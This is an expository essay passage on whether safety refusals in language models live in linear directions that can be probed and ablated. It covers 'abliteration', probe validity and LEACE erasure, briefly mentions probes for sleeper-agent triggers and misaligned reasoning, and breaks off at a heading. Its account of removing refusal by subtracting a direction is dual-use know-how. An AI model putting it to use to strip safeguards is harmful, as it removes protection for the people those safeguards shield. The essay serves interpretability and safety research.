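# Linear directions for safety in language models, and whether they can be linearly removed

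## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Before companies release one as a chat assistant, they train it further to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones, such as requests for help building a weapon. The network represents a request as long lists of numbers. Many studies have found that properties of the request, including whether it is harmful, correspond to single directions in the space of those numbers, and anyone who can change the numbers can subtract a direction. The argument that simple linear algebra can therefore remove a model's safeguard depends on several unstated steps, any of which can fail.

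### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector at one token position and one layer is called an activation.

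*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the layers as sharing one running vector per token, the residual stream. This vector has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

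The individual entries of the vector have no special status. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many entries, and do not expect a single entry to mean anything on its own.

Adding or subtracting a vector in the residual stream may not have a simple effect further on, even though the layers only ever add to the stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, explains why. If someone adds a vector at layer 10, every later layer receives a different input. The MLPs and the rescaling steps respond to that input non-linearly, so the change that arrives at layer 20 may not resemble the original vector. Linear edits often work anyway, but this is an empirical finding about trained models that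 the architecture does not guarantee.

### Refusal, and who can reach inside

Models learn to refuse mostly in the later rounds of training, when developers adjust the weights to favor helpful answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones. The weights are the fixed numbers that define the network, and activations are values that exist only while it runs. Chat software also wraps each request in template tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) measured activations at the tokens just after the request, when the model has processed the whole request but has not yet begun its answer.

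Who can interfere with this depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, record its activations on any prompt, and change its weights. They can also leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers send text and get text back.

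Hosted models have directions too. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic searched the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, a hosted model of undisclosed size. Among millions of directions, they found some for deception, sycophancy and dangerous or criminal content, and could change the model's output by manipulating them. They cautioned against reading too much into these findings, because representing lies is different from telling them. Still, the findings suggest that hosting a model prevents outsiders from accessing its directions but does not remove them.

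### Features as directions

The idea that meaning corresponds to direction predates chatbots. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a neural network to predict words in broadcast news and examined the vector it had learned for each word. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from "king" and added "woman", the result was very close to "queen". The same arithmetic answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical analogies (good is to better as rough is to what?), where guessing scores a small fraction of a percent. The effect was real but inconsistent, and it remained inconsistent in later work. GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026).

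Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the general claim into the form that spread, now known as the linear representation hypothesis: neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is roughly any meaningful property of the input, such as its language or its sentiment. An activation is then a sum,

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

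where Wᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. One reason to expect this is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, and otherwise cannot.

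*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that training pushes concepts towards linear form. This results from the goal of predicting the next token combined with the bias of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, towards certain solutions. The proof covers only the last layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, as Lee and colleagues observe, and nobody has a good explanation for this.

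A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. In small networks, Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that a model can use these to store more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, so one active feature slightly shifts the readings of others. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions a model needs if every feature must remain readable by a dot product. For m possible features, of which at most k are active at once, roughly k² log m dimensions are enough, and nearly that many are necessary. A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). A model could therefore store a feature as a direction but have too few dimensions for any linear method to read it accurately.

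The scope of the hypothesis is unsettled. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, looks false because language models arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle. The weak version is only that some features are directions, and Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample could refute it. They want each claim to specify one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". Refusal can be studied without settling this question, because an argument about safeguards requires only a particular safety-relevant property to be linear in a particular model, not every feature.

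### Reading a direction and removing it

Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. A model's average activation is (5, 5, 5) over many harmful requests and (2, 1, 5) over many harmless ones. The difference in means is the first average minus the second, (3, 4, 0). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

An activation's score on the feature is its dot product with u, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The harmful average scores 0.6×5 + 0.8×5 + 0×5 = 7, and the harmless average scores 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×5 = 2. A new request that scores 6.5 looks harmful, and one that scores 2.5 does not.

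A linear probe takes the same kind of reading, but a training procedure chooses the multipliers and a threshold to separate labelled examples as well as possible. If the probe also predicts well on examples outside its training set, the property is linearly decodable. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced such probes for image classifiers and compared them to thermometers, because they measure each layer without influencing the network. Researchers soon used them on language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom between 2016 and 2019, when people tested whether layers contained information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length.

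How well a linear probe detects a property can depend heavily on how the property is phrased. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

A probe and a difference in means can point in different directions, even when both classify well. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with a hypothetical case. Suppose a model represents the truth of a statement along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, tilts the probe away from the unrelated feature to reduce its interference. This improves classification, but the probe no longer points along the truth direction. The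 difference in means still does, provided that the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on Llama-2 models, directions from the difference in means classified about as well as the alternatives and had more effect on the model's output when the researchers intervened on them. Garg and colleagues make the general point that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model stores it.

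Directional ablation removes a direction u by subtracting from every activation x its component along u, which leaves x − (u·x)u. The harmful average above scored 7, so ablation subtracts 7u = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose dot product with u is 0. The harmless average scored 2, and subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from it also leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The two averages always coincide after ablation when the ablated direction is the difference between them. Individual activations may still differ in other respects, and a theorem on linear erasure gives the condition an edit must meet so that no linear probe can do better than guessing. One can also change the weights so that no layer writes along u, which has the same effect permanently. When u is the refusal direction, this is popularly called abliteration.

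### The premises

The argument that safeguards come off easily has five premises.

1. A safety-relevant property, such as whether a request is harmful, is linearly decodable. It might not be, if the model represents the property in a curved form, like the circle of weekdays, or in a space too crowded for a linear reading.

2. The model uses the direction that the probe finds. A property can be decodable and idle, because networks carry information that plays no part in what they do. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise.

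3. The directions that the model uses are few. It may use the one that the probe found and also many others, some of which matter only for certain topics or phrasings. Truth offers a warning here: in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), an instruction in the prompt to judge whether a factual statement was correct left the truth probe almost perpendicular, in some layers, to the one without the instruction.

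4. Those directions are separable from the model's general ability. Even a single direction could be one that the model also needs for other work. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), switching off a set of safety-critical neurons cut accuracy in mathematics by 18.19%, against 7.32% for the same number of random neurons.

5. A linear edit removes the directions, and nothing else restores them. Small, separable directions could still have a backup, since later layers can write back into the stream what an edit took out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) raises a related worry about edits to activations, which may suppress the visible symptoms and leave the underlying computation as it was.

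The conclusion is that whoever can edit the model can remove the safeguard cheaply.

Much of the argument's force comes from Arditi and colleagues, who suppressed refusal in all 13 of their models by ablating one direction in each. People had already removed the safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning, which takes further training and often a collection of harmful answers to train on. The linear edit needs neither, only two sets of requests to compare, which is roughly what "cheaply" means here. Fine-tuning would still be available if a developer managed to make one of the five premises false, so removing a safeguard would become harder but not impossible.

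## What it means that harm can be read off linearly

Premise 1 is that a linear probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, including requests outside its training set. Probes do this in many models, often with more than 90% accuracy, but what they detect is less clear. The harmful requests in a dataset usually differ from the harmless ones in topic, wording and length as well as in harm, and a probe will use any difference that lowers its error.

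### Fitting and scoring a probe

To build a harmfulness probe, researchers run labelled requests through a model and record one activation for each, usually at the last token or averaged over the last few. Logistic regression then learns a weight vector w and an offset b, which give each activation x a score s = w·x + b. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into an estimated probability that the request is harmful, so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe is less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample.

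Accuracy on held-out requests depends on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three harmful requests score 7, 6.5 and 3, and three harmless ones score 4, 2.5 and 2, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means the two averages are about 1.8 standard deviations apart, and the curves still overlap substantially.

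Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted such probes to four base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to chat. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe prompts share alarming words with the unsafe ones, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process. On types of prompt left out of their training data, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93. They could therefore distinguish safe from unsafe prompts before anyone had trained these models to refuse. Without refitting, the same probes worked about as well on the chat and reasoning models that developers later built from each base, although the direction between the safe and unsafe averages had rotated by 17° to 35°.

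### What the probes have found

The broadest survey of domains is *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026). They tested eight small models, of which four generate text and have 1 to 3 billion weights, and four are encoders such as BERT, which only turn text into vectors. For each domain they took 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts, found the layer where one direction best separated the two, and trained a probe there. They reported F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags. For Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was about 0.99 for finance and 0.98 for law, but only 0.79 to 0.83 for social media and about 0.75 for implicit hate speech. Across 16 other languages, the same model's best scores ranged from 0.75 in Arabic to 0.835 in German.

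The probes also beat ready-made safety filters in every domain, though the comparison is a little unfair, since each probe was trained on 500 examples from the same benchmark it was tested on. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a new direction for every domain and language, so despite the "single direction" in the title, their results do not establish that finance and hate speech share one.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for a different kind of harm, such as weapons, employment scams or racial hatred. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Mean accuracy on held-out data was 0.90. They stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and used singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much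 of the vectors' total squared length each accounts for. In every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of that total.

This result could come from one harmfulness direction behind 55 kinds of harm, or from the probes' choice of safe class. All the probes used a handful of Alpaca prompts as their safe class, so anything that distinguishes Alpaca from the harm dataset would show up in all 55. Some of the other results fit the second explanation. When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. The words that scored highest for "weapon" at one layer included "terrorism", but also "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The test set was also small. Each accuracy rests on two prompts, a tenth of the 20, unless the held-out tokens came from prompts that the probe had partly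 seen.

Harm categories look less unified in larger samples. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints throughout training, differences in means over 1,000 prompts per category give seven distinct but overlapping directions. The directions for violence, financial crime and drug offences are close together, and the direction for privacy violations is well apart from them. This arrangement persists from early training to the finished chat model.

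Probes also detect safety properties of the model's own behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. Its probes for harmful behaviour reached AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95, and a probe trained on one fine-tuned model performed better than chance on all the others. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) applied logistic regression to a version of GPT-2 that reasons in vectors instead of words, and found that the signal of misaligned reasoning was concentrated in the earliest steps. Tsatsos also describes work on "sleeper agents", models built to misbehave when they meet a trigger. One direction detected the trigger across agents with different hidden goals, as long as they shared a base model.

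### Why a perfect fit means nothing

Activation spaces are so large that a linear probe can fit almost any labels at all. Take 864 training requests and a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the width of Llama-3.1-8B. Put the activations in a matrix X with 864 rows, and write the labels as a vector y of +1s and −1s. A probe that fits perfectly is a solution w of

Xw = y,

which is 864 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the activations are in general position, meaning here that no row is a weighted sum of the others, this has a solution for every possible y. There are 2⁸⁶⁴ labellings, roughly 10²⁶⁰, and a flat boundary separates all of them, including "harmful" against "harmless", "written on a Tuesday" against the rest, and the results of 864 coin flips. Each labelling even has infinitely many solutions, with 3,232 dimensions of freedom left over.

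Real activations come close to this. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each, and in 152 of the 168 cases a linear classifier made no errors on its training data. That is almost no evidence about the model, because a probe can also fit random labels. Held-out accuracy is needed, since a probe trained on random labels can't predict new ones better than chance. In Olmo, probes trained on random labels had a mean AUROC of 0.51 on held-out requests over 20 runs, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Single runs strayed far from that mean at late checkpoints, however, so one run with shuffled labels is a poor control.

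Width may also matter because abstract concepts need a large space to become linear, as *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) argues. The paper compared models of different widths on a held-out set of emotions. Positive and negative emotions formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in smaller ones. Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, since the test examples were new, but wider models also tend to be better models, so width itself may not be the cause.

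### Control tasks

A probe can score well on held-out data by memorising items that appear in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

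| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one does nearly as well when trained on random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Even the linear probe scored 71.2% on random labels, though, because most test words had also appeared in training.

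*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high control score may not be due to the probe. The representation can already contain the information needed for a random task, perhaps most obviously word identity. Selectivity is then better interpreted as a comparison between two tasks on the same activations than as a measure of the probe's quality.

When a probe classifies whole requests, its control has to reproduce whatever feature recurs across them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of reasoning help a model answer directly. Later positions in the chain succeed less often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position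 and label. The real probes beat the controls by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average. With harmful requests, the recurring feature is usually the style of the dataset. For any property defined by two sets of items, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparing the probe with both a random-label control and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets.

### Wording, topic and source

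Harmfulness probes often do little better than simple baselines. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and all scored above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, already scored 94% to 98%.

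The researchers then tested probes trained on one harmful dataset on HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, and the probes flagged between 0% and 31% of its prompts. In a second test, they replaced the harmful words in familiar prompts but kept the form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets.

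In Olmo, a harmfulness direction separates held-out requests almost perfectly even before training, when the weights are still random. The untrained network has learned nothing about harm, but the two datasets use different words, and different words produce different activations even in a random network. Rewriting the test requests in new vocabulary lowers the early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, while violence and privacy stay nearly perfect. With Wang and colleagues' bread-for-bomb prompts as the harmless class, AUROC starts at about chance in the untrained network and rises during training. This rise is better evidence of learned content than the near-perfect scores are.

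Several checks answer these objections, at least in part:

- **Topic and phrasing.** Matched pairs hold them fixed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) estimates its direction from pairs such as building an explosive device at home and building a birdhouse at home. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) adds that both members of a pair, and all prompts from one template, should fall on the same side of the split between training and test data.
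- **Vocabulary and length.** A text-only classifier on the same data shows how far they go. On XSTest, Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.51 from length alone and 0.73 from the best text classifier, against at least 0.88 for the probes.
- **Source.** The probe has to face a dataset that somebody else wrote. On prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, Tsatsos's probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and their lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

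On OR-Bench, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful, but at most 3% of everyday instructions. This means the probes partly detect whether a request sounds harmful.

Some of the collapse on new data comes from using a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off on entirely harmful sets, so a uniform drop in scores could take a probe from 99% to 0% even if it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. Tsatsos found something similar with a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest but 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench, where the ranking was mediocre but well above chance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) ranked prompts from nine malicious datasets against one shared pool of harmless prompts. It found that giving the model a classification task after the request made probes transfer somewhat better,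 but it does not claim that they detect true harmfulness.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on every dataset tested. They did not ask the models about the bread-for-bomb prompts, which would have been a more informative test. Still, the probes probably missed information that the models had, since only the models judged prompts from different sources consistently.

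On balance, premise 1 holds, but in a weaker form than the headline accuracies suggest. The best evidence for it is XSTest, where the probes still do well even though a prompt's wording is a weak clue to whether it is harmful. The probes seem to detect a mixture of harm and its usual wording, in proportions that vary with the data.

### What activations carry and what the model uses

Even a flawless probe would leave premise 2 open. The model uses a decodable property, in the sense that matters for safeguards, if changing that part of the activations changes what the model goes on to do. It is easy to construct a case that fails this test. Suppose that all later layers read the residual stream only through a matrix W, and that Wu = 0 for some direction u. Then

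W(x − (u·x)u) = Wx,

so removing u has no effect on the output, however well a probe reads harm along it. BERT is a practical example. Its activations supported an F1 of 0.96 on unsafe finance prompts, and it has no refusals for them to influence.

Ermellino and colleagues tested whether a probe's direction is causally involved in the model's decisions. They took the activations of unsafe prompts that the probe had correctly labeled, subtracted a multiple α of the probe's unit direction, and ran the same probe on the result. Nearly all the labels flipped to "safe", while subtracting random directions flipped few, and they concluded that the direction is causally involved. But the subtraction lowers the probe's score by exactly α times the length of its weight vector w, so every label must flip once α is large enough. The model produced no text at any point, and the experiment tests only the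 probe.

Shah and colleagues ablated all 55 directions in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested its responses to 100 harmful prompts. Safe responses went from 89% to 91%, when they should have become less common if the model's safe behaviour depended on those directions. Either the model was not using the directions, or it was using something that the ablation left behind. The second is quite possible, because new probes trained after the removal of each direction still reached 0.87.

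In Olmo, a direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without reliably controlling refusal. The direction computed from the model's random initial weights separates the two kinds of request well at late checkpoints, because the words that distinguish them can still be read from the activations. But directions from the start of training garble the text or fail to control refusal reliably when added to the finished chat model's activations. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onward do shift its refusal rate as expected, with little loss of coherence at modest strengths.

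## What a linear edit can erase, and what it leaves

After Shah and colleagues removed their probes' directions from Llama's activations, newly trained probes still reached 0.87. Other linear edits can remove more. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves which edits prevent every linear probe from detecting a concept, and which of those edits changes the activations least. This guarantee covers only linear probes, so information about the concept can remain in the activations, as an example with four requests and two numbers per activation shows.

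### Equal averages

Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (3, 2) and (3, −2), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The harmful average is (3, 0), the harmless average is (1, 0), and the difference in means points along r̂ = (1, 0). Directional ablation of r̂, written with matrices, is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx,

where r̂ᵀx is the dot product of r̂ and x. Here it sets the first coordinate to zero. The harmful points become (0, 2) and (0, −2), the harmless ones become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and both averages are now (0, 0).

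Belrose and colleagues say that activations linearly guard a property if, whatever convex loss is used, no linear predictor of the property, b + w·x, has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss used to train probes are both convex. They prove that activations linearly guard a property exactly when every class of the property has the same average activation.

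One half of the proof assumes that harmful and harmless requests have the same average activation, μ. A linear predictor's average prediction is then b + w·μ for both classes. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average prediction. Guessing b + w·μ every time would therefore do at least as well as the predictor.

The other half shows that any difference in the averages helps some probe. Let p be the share of harmful requests, and start from the best constant guess under logistic loss, which gives every request a probability p of being harmful. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights w is then

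p(1 − p)(μ_harmless − μ_harmful).

If the averages differ, this slope is nonzero, and a small step against it lowers the loss. The constant guess is therefore not the best linear predictor.

In the example, only the second coordinate still varies after the projection. A probe that scores each request as ½ + c·x₂, with a target of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 2.5c², because any c that lowers the error on (0, 2) raises it by more on (0, −2). The error is smallest at c = 0, where the probe gives every request the same score of ½.

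The edit has to remove the difference completely. If it only halved the first coordinate, a new probe could double its weight on that coordinate and do as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports this result for an edit that shrinks directions without deleting them. Averaged over three models and seven properties, new probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 and an AUROC of 0.928 both before and after the edit.

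The theorem may also explain why Shah and colleagues' new probes did so well. Removing a direction makes the averages equal only if the difference between them lies along that direction, and it usually doesn't lie along a probe's direction.

### The least damaging edit

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one with the smallest mean squared change among all affine edits, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. Its formula is

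x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average over all activations. The matrix W whitens them: it rescales the space so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. In the whitened space, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. With only two classes, this simplifies to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

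For the four points, LEACE differs from the simple projection only in setting the first coordinate to its average of 2 instead of to zero. Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. The projection moves the harmful points by 3 and the harmless ones by 1, so its mean squared change is 5.

Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. Adding half of each point's second coordinate to its first moves the harmful points to (4, 2) and (2, −2) and the harmless ones to (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), but leaves the averages at (3, 0) and (1, 0). Setting every point's first coordinate to 2 makes the averages equal, with a mean squared change of 1.625, but it also removes the part of the first coordinate that came from the second. The edit could have kept that part, because it doesn't contribute to the difference in means and the second coordinate survives anyway. LEACE keeps it by setting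 the first coordinate to 2 + x₂/2, where x₂ is the second coordinate, and its mean squared change is 1.

By the theorem, both edits must eliminate the direction (1, 0), so both move points along it. An orthogonal projection moves them onto a line perpendicular to (1, 0), while LEACE moves them onto a slanted line that follows the correlation in the data, which makes it an oblique projection. The two coincide only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated, as in the original example. In the LEACE formula, the term δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is, up to scale, the score of a probe fitted by least squares, so LEACE measures each point along the probe's direction but moves it along the difference in means.

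Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection can make vectors longer. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE throughout a network, activations at some layers grew until the model's output became NaN (not a number). They fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

Researchers commonly subtracted an activation's component along a difference in means before anyone connected the practice to this theory. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls this steering in erasure mode and proves that it is a special case of LEACE when the activations have an average of zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. Without those conditions, the subtraction still makes the two means equal, but it is generally not the smallest edit that does so.

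### Removing one probe after another

An older method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), removes probes' directions instead. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects the activations onto the classifier's null space (the vectors it scores as zero), and repeats this with a new classifier on the projected activations until no classifier beats guessing the most common class.

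The correlated version of the example shows why one round of INLP may not be enough. A least-squares probe there points along (1, −0.5) and separates the classes perfectly. Projecting out that direction reduces the difference in means from (2, 0) to (0.4, 0.8), but a new classifier can still get three of the four points right. INLP would then run a second round and delete the only remaining dimension. Projecting out (1, 0) would have made the class means equal in one step and kept the second coordinate.

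Something similar happens in real models. To remove parts of speech from BERT, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 dimensions and still left classifiers doing better than guessing. LEACE needed to remove only 17. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one projection along the difference in means hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed other relations between words less. INLP did better on one standard test of bias.

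Collateral damage makes it hard to tell what a model was using. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased three grammatical properties from BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are their results for grammatical dependencies, such as being the subject of a verb:

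| Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasure (%) | Accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 94.1 | – |
| INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Difference in means | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

Removing random directions damaged BERT even more than INLP did, so the INLP result alone doesn't show that BERT depends almost entirely on grammatical dependencies. The other two methods show a smaller effect that can't be explained by the random control.

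### What equal averages leave behind

After the projection, the four points are (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The rule "harmful if the second coordinate is above 1.5" classifies three of them correctly, while the best constant guess gets two. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy ignores how far off a wrong prediction is, so the large error on (0, −2) counts the same as a small one. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy, and under their definition these four points are not guarded.

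The gap between the two definitions can be large. If 99 harmful requests score 1, one scores −99 and all 100 harmless requests score 0, the two groups have equal averages, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 requests correctly. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) give a related warning about approximate guarding in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. A classifier that always gives the right answer a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, but its loss is almost the same as that of a classifier that always assigns one half.

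A non-linear classifier can do better still. The absolute value of the second coordinate, x₂, is 2 for both harmful points and 1 for both harmless ones, so it separates them perfectly. Two artificial neurons can compute it, one passing on x₂ when x₂ is positive and the other passing on −x₂ when x₂ is negative. Every MLP layer in a language model contains thousands of neurons that could do this kind of computation. When Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on word vectors for 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with a single hidden layer still got 85.0%.

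Even a final layer that computes only linear scores can recover the property if it has more than two possible outputs. For example, if three outputs have the scores x₂, −x₂ and 1.5, and the highest score wins, the first output wins for (0, 2), the second for (0, −2), and the third for both harmless points. A language model scores possible next tokens in the same way, so in principle it could begin a refusal in either of the first two cases. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, after removing gender with a linear method. Classifiers trained to leak gender through their choice of label recovered it perfectly with four to eight labels. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked much less.

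The property can also stay linearly readable within part of the data. Among the points whose second coordinate is positive, (0, 2) is harmful and (0, 1) is harmless, and a threshold separates them. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in four image models. They used LEACE to erase one attribute from each of 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in every model the erased attribute remained detectable among images that had the same value of the other attribute. They also note that the guarantee covers only the sample used to fit the edit. A probe that scores at chance on that sample does so by construction, so its score provides no evidence about new requests.

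It is much harder to erase a property so that non-linear probes can't detect it either. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, in general, no practical method can do this without destroying other information, because the property could be hidden in a representation as thoroughly as if it were encrypted. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains a network to produce an erased version of each representation. A second network must rebuild the original from the erased version and the property. The paper proves that erasure is complete if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is statistically independent of the property, but training may not meet either condition exactly. The proof also assumes that the property is independent of everything else worth keeping.

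### Later layers can restore the property

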